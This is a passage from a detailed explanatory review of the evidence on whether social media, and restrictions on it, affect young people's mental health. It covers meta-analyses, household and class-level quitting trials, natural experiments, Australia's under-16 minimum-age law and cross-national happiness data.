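| Less than a week | −0.17 (−0.28 to −0.05) | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.10) |
| Laboratory | 0.12 (−0.09 to 0.34) | 0.08 (−0.15 to 0.32) |

The averages are similar, but in Jané's version every interval includes zero. Jané also objects that Haidt and Rausch drew up their categories after the results were known, and that dividing a continuous quantity like trial length into groups loses information.

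This reanalysis doesn't support Ferguson's conclusion either. The studies differ so much that the true effects probably range from −0.41 to 0.59 SD, so an average near zero doesn't mean that using less never has an effect. Some interventions may have helped people a good deal, while others may have made them feel worse.

The withdrawal theory is plausible, but it needs a better test. Its supporters can count both feeling worse after two days and feeling better after three weeks as evidence of harm. A student might instead feel worse after two days because she misses her friends. Trials that recorded people's mood every day for a month could show whether the same people get worse and then better.

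### How the choice of studies changes the answer

The dispute also concerned plain errors. In one laboratory study, some participants spent 30 minutes on social media and others sat alone in a room with nothing to do. Ferguson compared these two groups and recorded a large benefit from social media. David Stein, an independent researcher, argued in the third part of the same After Babel series that enforced boredom is not a fair comparison. He instead used the fall in the social media group's own mood, which also has a weakness because it doesn't compare randomly assigned groups.

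Changing this one number alone made Ferguson's overall result statistically significant. Stein then changed another effect size, corrected three sample sizes and removed two studies that did not meet Ferguson's own inclusion criteria, and the average rose further. According to his critics, Ferguson acknowledged errors in the sample sizes and said he would check the effect sizes and publish corrections.

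Two newer meta-analyses are based on their own literature searches. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 articles covering 5,544 people. A preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, covers 35 studies and 7,160 people. The table shows how the estimate depends on what is included.

| What the average includes | Benefit of using less, in SD (95% confidence interval) |
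|---|---|
| Ferguson's 27 studies | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| The same, with one effect size changed | 0.11 (0.002 to 0.21) |
| The same, with all of Stein's corrections | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| Only the 11 of Ferguson's studies that measured depression or anxiety | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.40) |
| Burnell and colleagues, all measures of well-being | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, depression only | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32) |

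Meta-analyses of other selections of trials reach different results. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) found a benefit when it pooled ten trials that measured depression. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes a meta-analysis by Laura Lemahieu and colleagues that found no benefit. It included only trials in which adults gave up social media completely.

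That contrast would make sense if people value some of their time on social media, because cutting down lets them keep the part they like best and quitting doesn't. But this is a guess, since Burnell and colleagues found no consistent difference between kinds of restriction.

They found no consistent effect of trial length either. The preprint did find larger effects on depression in longer trials, and Thrul, Devkota and colleagues defend the importance of length in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, published in the same journal as Ferguson's paper. But the Facebook and Instagram experiment kept people away for longer than any of the seven earlier comparable trials and found smaller effects than most of them. Longer trials may well be more informative, but the evidence that they find larger benefits is mixed.

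Small trials also have more influence on these averages than one might expect. The usual method gives each study a weight of

weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the uncertainty due to the study's sample size and τ² is the variation in true effects between studies. In Jané's version of Ferguson's data, τ² is about 0.056. A trial with 1,661 people has a v of about 0.002 and so a weight of 17, while a trial with 88 people has a v of about 0.047 and a weight of 10. The first trial has nineteen times as many people but less than twice the influence. With the same τ², even the 17,802 people who completed the Facebook experiment would earn it a weight of only about 18.

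This is reasonable if effects really vary, since one huge trial of American adults doesn't measure the effect on Italian students. But if researchers are more likely to publish a small trial when it finds a benefit, the average will be too high. The seven earlier trials that Allcott and colleagues reviewed had an average effect of 0.11 SD, roughly twice the effect in their own much larger experiment. Using less social media for a few weeks probably has a small benefit for young adults who volunteer.

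### The missing teenagers

These results provide little direct evidence about 13-year-olds. The participants in Burnell and colleagues' meta-analysis were all adults or college students, with an average age of 23, and 70% were female. ScienceBlog cites a 2026 review of 40 randomised experiments on restricting social media, none of which included anyone under 16.

The effect on younger teenagers could be larger or smaller. They may be more easily hurt by comparing themselves with others, but they may also lose more when they can't message their friends. The Danish experiment with delays and prompts did include 13-year-olds, but it made apps slower to open instead of restricting them.

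For *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a study commissioned by the British government, the research company Savanta carried out 309 interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds and their parents. Each family then either tried one of three social media restrictions for most of May 2026 or made no change, and Savanta interviewed the families again in June. The restrictions covered Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit, but not YouTube or WhatsApp.

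The first restriction was a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app. Families broke it more often than the other restrictions. Teenagers complained that it cut them off in the middle of conversations, though some said it made them think about how to spend their time.

The second was a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. It led to the most consistent reports of better sleep, families found it the easiest to enforce, and many kept it after the study. It would have kept the girl who watches videos in bed from starting, unless she switched to YouTube. But many teenagers moved their use to earlier in the evening or to the early morning, so the curfew may have improved their sleep more than it reduced their total hours of use.

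The third was to delete the apps. Teenagers reported better concentration and, after a difficult first week, a sense of calm. They also lost the most contact with friends, and most thought deletion was too extreme to keep up.

Participants in all three groups said they felt irritated at first but calm after about a week. This fits the withdrawal theory, although people also get used to losing things they were never addicted to.

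The study was qualitative, so it has no effect sizes to compare with those from the trials. Savanta did not monitor anyone's devices and warns that the study can't establish cause and effect. It took some account of families' preferences when forming the groups, and some participants switched to a restriction they found easier. The curfew may therefore have looked more workable partly because families who disliked the other options chose it. The month also included a school holiday with good weather, which would have made it easier to see friends outdoors.

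Many of the teenagers felt left out because their friends were still online. They were more willing to accept a restriction if it applied to everyone.

### One person leaving and everyone leaving

The randomised trials also face the problem that restrictions may work differently when they apply to everyone. Haidt and others claim that the mass adoption of social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health since about 2012. Critics reply that the effects of quitting in these trials are too small for that to be true. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that the trials don't test this claim, and gives three reasons why the critics' conclusion doesn't follow.

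First, quitting social media may not undo the effects of joining. A girl who joins at 14 may get into the habit of comparing herself with other people, and keep the habit after she quits at 16. A trial of quitting would then show little benefit for her, even though joining had done her lasting harm.

Second, the trials last weeks, whereas teenagers use social media for years. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare 16-year-olds who had used it for two years with 16-year-olds who never had. Existing trials instead take people who have used it for years and compare those who stop for three weeks with those who continue. The benefits of stopping might grow over time, or they might fade as people get used to being without it.

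The third and most important reason is that, in most trials, one person quits while her friends stay on. They may still show her posts, pass on their own anxieties, or make plans in a group chat she can't see. Felton compares her to the only person who gives up smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers, but stresses that this isn't meant to suggest social media is as harmful as smoking.

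Let Y be a person's mood, which depends on what she does and on what everyone else does.

effect of quitting alone = Y(she quits, others stay) − Y(she stays, others stay)

effect of everyone quitting = Y(she quits, others quit) − Y(she stays, others stay)

Suppose a girl's mood is 60 out of 100 when she and her friends all use social media, 61 when only she quits, and 65 when they all quit. An ordinary trial, in which her friends stay online, would find an effect of 1 point. It would not detect the other 4 points, which come from her friends quitting too.

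So small effects in these trials don't refute the claim about mass adoption. But Felton's argument doesn't show that the claim is true, and Felton doesn't say it does. The third number in the example could just as well be 58 if teenagers without social media hardly saw each other, and the trials of individuals don't rule this out.

If a small benefit from three weeks off is poor evidence against Haidt's theory, it is also poor evidence in its favour. The preprint on social media constraints estimates that a short worldwide reduction in use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. It applies results from people who mostly cut down individually to a world in which everybody does, which is the step Felton questions. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) argues that the harm is large enough to change trends across populations, and establishing that requires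 evidence about populations.

For some purposes, it is right to measure the effect of one person quitting while everyone else stays on. A parent deciding whether to let her daughter have an account can't remove other people's accounts. The claim that feeds exploit weak self-control is also partly about individuals, since a girl can lose fifty minutes of sleep to her feed whatever her friends are doing.

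### Quitting together

The best way to measure the effect of people leaving social media together is to assign whole groups at random. Researchers from Princeton University and the Indonesian polling company SMRC came close to this in a trial that ended in January 2026. Going door to door in 30 cities, they recruited 1,502 adults who used social media almost every day (SMRC, *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental*, 2026). They asked 399 to give it up for a month and 701 to do so along with any other willing adults in their household. The remaining 402 carried on as usual.

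| Change relative to the control group, in points out of 100 | Quit alone | Quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Better sleep | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Less anxiety | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Less depression | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Better overall mental health | 0.8 | 1.6 |

People who quit with their households improved more than those who quit alone on three of these four measures. In the formal analysis, quitting alone significantly improved only sleep, while quitting as a household also significantly reduced anxiety and improved overall mental health. SMRC concludes that quitting as a household has broader benefits.

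That may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The household group was much larger, so a benefit of the same size would more easily reach statistical significance there. The conclusion depends on a difference between the two kinds of quitting, but SMRC doesn't report a test of that difference. Its claim that quitting "restores" mental health is also too strong for a change of one or two points from a starting average of 71.

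The trial could also understate the benefit of quitting together. Felton cites a paper, apparently on the same experiment, that reports that only about a third of the other household members gave up social media. A household also isn't the group that matters most to a teenager, whose friends will still be making plans on Snapchat if her parents leave Facebook.

A trial in Bradford, in the north of England, should come much closer to what Felton has in mind. The IRL Trial, whose leaders include Amy Orben, restricts social media for entire school classes and compares them with other classes. Savanta still described it as forthcoming in July 2026, and no results are available yet. It won't test what would happen if a generation never joined social media, and pupils in the restricted classes will still have friends elsewhere who are online. Researchers at New York University are running a larger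 trial in 23 countries, with more than 8,000 participants expected. CSMaP's *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a reduction of only two weeks, however, so that trial can't show the effects of using less for years.

### Why these trials can't isolate the ranking

Someone who gives up an app loses everything else on it along with the ranking, and probably moves to another feed. In the largest experiment, leaving Facebook cut time on Facebook by 37 minutes a day but cut total time on phone apps by only 9. People who left Instagram used it for 20 minutes less a day, but their total time did not clearly fall. They spent some of the difference on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank what they show. Their mood improved slightly, but this can't be due to more time away from their phones, and they had not given up ranked feeds. Allcott and colleagues think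 the most likely explanation is that using Instagram is a different experience from using the apps that replaced it.

To separate the effect of personalised ranking from that of the rest of the app, a trial needs three groups: one that keeps the app as it is, one that keeps it without personalised ranking, and one that gives it up. The Douyin experiment had this design, and the people who gave up the app ended up with somewhat worse mental health. If teenagers responded the same way, deleting the app would be the wrong test of the ranking's effect on them, because losing everything else in the app could hide the benefit of losing the ranking.

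## Evidence from whole populations

Most trials of individuals can't show what happens when a whole school or country starts using social media. Natural experiments sometimes can, but good ones are rare. The best known involves Facebook's early years, and the newest is Australia's minimum age of 16.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook began in 2004 as a website for college students and opened to the general public in 2006. In between, it reached some campuses before others, according to the American Economic Association. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates of its arrival on campuses with a long-running national survey of students' health.

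The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that College A gets Facebook one autumn and College B doesn't. Over the next year, the share of students with poor mental health rises from 20% to 25% at A and from 18% to 21% at B. The 3-point rise at B is an estimate of how much the share at A would have risen without Facebook, perhaps because jobs were getting harder to find. That leaves 2 points of A's 5-point rise to attribute to Facebook. Comparing the two colleges on a single date would mix up Facebook's effect with the effects of every other difference between them, and comparing only College A before and after would mix it up with the effects of everything else that changed that year.

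The method is valid only if the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. That could be wrong, since Facebook started at Harvard, and Harvard's students may have been changing differently from community college students anyway.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (SD). *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports the result as a 9% increase in depression and a 12% increase in generalised anxiety disorder. These are relative increases, so if 20 in every 100 students had been depressed before, nearly 22 would be depressed afterwards. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had damaged their academic work. Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook harmed students' mental health mainly by leading them to compare themselves unfavourably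 with others.

In the largest deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook improved adults' emotional state by 0.060 SD. The college figure is a little larger. Felton's argument about friends who stay online would predict this, because the college figure measures the effect of Facebook reaching a whole campus, including students who never joined. But the two studies used different questions with different people, about 15 years apart, so the gap between their results is weak evidence for this or any other explanation.

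The college study is probably the best evidence that social media can harm the mental health of a whole group, but it is much less useful for judging today's feeds. The users were college students, not 13-year-olds. According to *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on a statistics blog, the site they used had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Ranked videos and autoplay therefore can't have caused the harm, and social comparison could explain it even if students had no trouble logging off. Once every college had Facebook, there was also no comparison group left, so the study can't show what ten years of use would do.

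### Faster internet in Europe

A chapter by Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy in the *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues) uses differences in internet speed. Unhappy people may choose to go online more, but they don't directly choose how fast their local connection is.

In a hypothetical pair of similar towns, people in the one with the faster internet connection spend an hour more online each day and rate their lives 0.1 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. If connection speed affects these ratings only through time spent online, the extra hour must have lowered them by 0.1 points. Economists call connection speed an instrument when it is used in this way.

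Ozkok and colleagues applied this method to surveys from 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024. They found that internet use lowered well-being, an effect that did not appear in ordinary comparisons of users. The effect was strongly negative for people born from 1997 onwards, moderately negative for those born between 1981 and 1996, close to zero for Generation X, and slightly positive for baby boomers.

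They also found that internet use was good for people when few others like them used social media, and increasingly bad as more did. We would expect this if a girl suffers from her friends' use as well as her own.

The study assumes that connection speed affects happiness only through time online, and this is its weak point. Fast connections tend to reach prosperous cities first, and they may cause local shops to close or change which jobs are available. The difference between generations makes this less worrying, since shop closures should upset older people too. But the study measured internet use in general, and by 2024 its youngest generation included people aged 27, so it provides little direct evidence about children on social media.

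### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, eSafety, applies the law to ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. Children who keep an account face no penalty, and neither do their parents. The law doesn't forbid children to watch videos, and a 13-year-old who loses her account may still be able to watch them without logging in, or on her brother's account.

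The companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. But *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from the regulator, eSafety, describes serious gaps. Some platforms encouraged children who had already said they were under 16 to try an age check, and in some cases children could repeat the same check until they passed.

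eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers from the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before the law took effect and about three months afterwards.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child thinks most children of the same age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
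| Child thinks children without social media miss out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent is unaware that the child used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. Half of those who still had an account said this was because the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. About 37% had listed their age as 16 or over, and fewer had got help from a parent or used software that disguises their location.

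Children reported using messaging apps and online games more often than before, and more of them used Pinterest, which the regulator hadn't counted among the restricted platforms. Girls used social media as often as before and messaged more, while boys used social media less often.

The changes in what children believe may matter more in the long run. If students stay on TikTok because everyone else does, believing that others are leaving could help them leave too. So far, the belief has changed more than the behaviour. Agreement that most children use social media fell by 11 points, while use fell by 4.

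eSafety's survey has no comparison group of children whom the law didn't affect. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, and use normally rises with age, so the law may have reduced use by more than the table suggests.

### Comparing 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, used a method called regression discontinuity to compare teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups differ very little, except that the law covers only the younger one. If the law works, social media use should jump at the 16th birthday.

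The researchers surveyed 408 adolescents aged roughly 12 to 17 before the law and again about three months after it took effect. They found no clear jump at age 16, but their test could hardly have detected one. The test for daily use relied on 49 adolescents just under 16 and 38 just over. The estimated difference was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, which rules out almost no possible effect. The result for time spent was also inconclusive.

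The simple averages are more encouraging for the law's supporters. The share using social media daily fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Comparing these two changes, as in the Facebook study, gives an 18-point difference in the direction the government wanted. However, this wasn't the researchers' planned test, the older group had only about 100 members, and daily use barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, whom the law also covers.

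Even a much larger study of this kind would miss part of the law's intended effect. If most 15-year-olds left Snapchat, their 16-year-old friends would have fewer people to talk to there and might leave as well. Use would then drop in both age groups, and the jump in use at the 16th birthday would shrink even though the law was working better.

Other countries could provide a better comparison. The British government announced plans in June 2026 to stop platforms from serving under-16s, and France's National Assembly has passed a ban on accounts for under-15s. If such laws start at different times, researchers could compare countries as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges, though there are far fewer countries and they differ much more from one another.

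### What Australia shows about well-being so far

Most children in the eSafety survey reported little or no change in their well-being, their offline activities or their problematic use, and 65% thought the law had not affected them. By March there was no discernible drop in under-16s' reports of cyberbullying and image-based abuse, according to Michael West Media's *‘A bit messy’*. But more than four in five of the children surveyed were still using social media, so these results don't show what would happen if most of them left.

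The results so far show that a law requiring "reasonable steps" did not quickly get most children off these platforms. Enforcement may become stricter. In October 2026 the government was preparing to sue the owners of Facebook, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that opponents of the law have gone to court, with hearings due in November.

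More data are expected. eSafety scheduled surveys for six, 12 and 24 months after the law began, and plans to add phone tracking and official records. Barnes and colleagues planned to question their participants again in December 2026. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study designed to measure young adolescents' mental health in four waves. These studies can reveal little about the effect of leaving social media unless many more children leave.

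### Where young people have become less happy

If social media has made a generation unhappy, young people's well-being should have fallen where they adopted it. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) compares how people in 136 countries rated their lives from 0 to 10 in 2006–2010 and in 2023–2025. Average ratings among people under 25 rose in 85 of the countries. They fell by an average of 0.86 points in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which all rank near the bottom for change over the period. Western Europe is the only other region where young people's well-being fell both in absolute terms and relative to that of older adults.

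Differences in use don't explain this pattern. Young people across the world use social media about equally and in similar ways. In Latin America, young people use it heavily and have high well-being. Helliwell and colleagues report that between 20% and 40% of users in the Middle East and North Africa spend more than five hours a day on social media, yet young people's well-being there has not fallen. Heavy users in the region are still more stressed and depressed than other people.

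Several explanations could reconcile these findings. Rising incomes may have increased young people's happiness in poorer countries by more than social media lowered it. Social media may do more damage in some societies than in others. Or unhappy people everywhere may use social media more, in which case it needn't lower anyone's happiness.

Life ratings also don't measure mental health. A young woman in a growing economy might rate her life more highly than her older sister did at the same age and still be more anxious. Worry has become more common among young people well beyond the English-speaking countries, although anger has become less common everywhere.

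### Girls, boys and the size of the decline

The link between use and unhappiness differs by sex as well as by region. In a 2022 survey, more than 270,000 students aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries reported their social media use and their satisfaction with life. In Western Europe, girls who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower than girls who used it for less than one hour. Elsewhere the gap for girls was roughly half as large. For boys, the gap was almost half a point in Western Europe and practically zero in the other countries.

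These figures give a rough estimate of how much of a decline social media could explain. Suppose, generously, that social media causes the entire gap between the heaviest and lightest users in Western Europe, and that the average teenager there is now halfway between them. It would then have lowered girls' ratings by about half a point and boys' by about a quarter of a point. That would be a serious effect. The survey didn't cover the four English-speaking countries, but if the effect were the same there, it would explain less than half of their 0.86-point fall.

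A critic of social media could fairly object that the calculation leaves out harm to light users whose friends are always on their phones. Such harm would lower everyone's ratings without widening the gap between light and heavy users.

The same survey offers some support for the more specific complaint about feeds. Using the internet for communication, news, learning or making content was associated with higher life satisfaction, while social media, gaming and browsing for fun were associated with lower. In separate data from Latin America, using platforms built for keeping in touch was associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms driven by algorithmic feeds tended to be associated with less. The Dutch diary study found a similar split between apps. None of these comparisons shows what would happen to the same teenagers if their feeds were in date order.

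### Rival explanations

Something other than social media, such as school, may have changed in the countries where young people became less happy. For girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school was associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as that for moving from heavy to light social media use. Across all 47 countries, it was six times as large. As with social media, the link may run both ways, since an unhappy girl is less likely to feel that she belongs at school.

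Ozkok and colleagues found that young Europeans, especially women, have lost more trust in other people and in institutions than older Europeans have, and that they meet friends less often. If teenagers stopped meeting because they had phones, losing time with friends is one of the ways social media does harm. If they stopped because parents became more protective or youth clubs closed, losing that time is a rival explanation to social media, and teenagers may have turned to phones because they had less to do.

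Young people may also have become more willing to describe ordinary unhappiness as illness. This could raise reported depression even if they felt no different, but it is a less plausible explanation for their lower ratings of life as a whole.

The World Happiness Report concludes that heavy social media use, especially in some countries, provides "an important part of the ..." for the decline, but not all of it. This seems a reasonable reading of mostly correlational data, though "important" could mean a tenth of the decline or half of it.

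### Haidt and Rausch's two questions

In the same report, Haidt and Rausch make the strongest published case against social media. They separate two questions that people often confuse. The "product safety question" is whether social media is reasonably safe for children and adolescents. The "historical trends question" is whether its rapid adoption in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness that followed in many Western countries.

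They answer the first question with seven lines of evidence:

1. surveys of young people
2. surveys of parents, teachers and clinicians
3. companies' internal documents
4. studies that compare people at one point in time
5. studies that follow people over time
6. experiments in which people use social media less
7. natural experiments

Seven lines of evidence that agree are more convincing than one, but these seven are not independent, because the same bias can affect more than one of them. A mother who has read that Instagram causes depression may say so in a survey, and so may her daughter. Trouble at home can distort both kinds of observational study. The experiments also had few participants under 16.

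The product safety question is still useful, because a product can be unsafe even if it does the average child no harm. Haidt and Rausch call the evidence of direct harms, such as cyberbullying and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), "overwhelming". They describe the evidence of indirect harms, such as depression, with the weaker word "compelling". A regulator could find a platform unsafe because of sextortion alone, whatever researchers conclude about depression.

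The difficulty is the word "reasonably". Many children are injured on bicycles every year, but most parents still buy them because cycling has benefits that children can't get without some risk. To judge a platform in the same way, we need to know not only what harm it does, but also how much children gain from it and whether a safer version would keep most of that gain.

Haidt and Rausch also answer yes to the historical question, partly because they think harm on such a scale must show up in national trends. This step is weaker, because blackmail can ruin thousands of lives without accounting for a rise in depression among millions. To explain the trend, social media has to cause enough depression, at the right time and in the right countries, and the international data make it hard to show that the countries match. Their claim is about Western nations, so happier young people in Latin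 America don't refute it. But Haidt and Rausch still need to explain why a product used worldwide increased depression in only some countries.

### What the two sides dispute

Part of the dispute is factual, and better studies could in principle settle it. Candice Odgers, the psychologist who debated Haidt in 2024, argues that the associations are small and that young people who already have mental health problems may be the ones who turn to social media.

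In their chapter of the World Happiness Report, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski examined three high-profile reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The three drew on similar types of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped, and they differed in how accurately they cited studies and how openly they acknowledged limitations. Expert bodies may therefore disagree partly because they have read different papers. This is a good reason to distrust any single summary, including one that supports the critics, but it doesn't show which summary is right.

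Despite their opposing rhetoric, many people on both sides could accept that a typical effect on mood is about 0.1 SD. They disagree about whether that is large, which depends on whether one is considering a single teenager or a whole population.

The deepest disagreement is over the burden of proof. Haidt and Rausch treat social media as a product, so doubts about its safety count against it. Many of their critics think an age limit is what needs justifying, because it would deprive millions of young people of something that may benefit them. More data can't settle this, because it depends on whether it would be worse to leave children exposed to a harmful product or to cut them off from a mostly harmless one.

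It would be more sensible to require stronger evidence for measures that take more away from children. Moderate evidence should be enough to turn off autoplay by default for 13-year-olds, who lose little because they can turn it back on. Closing every account held by a 15-year-old takes away her group chats as well as her feed, so a government should have stronger evidence that she will be better off before doing this.
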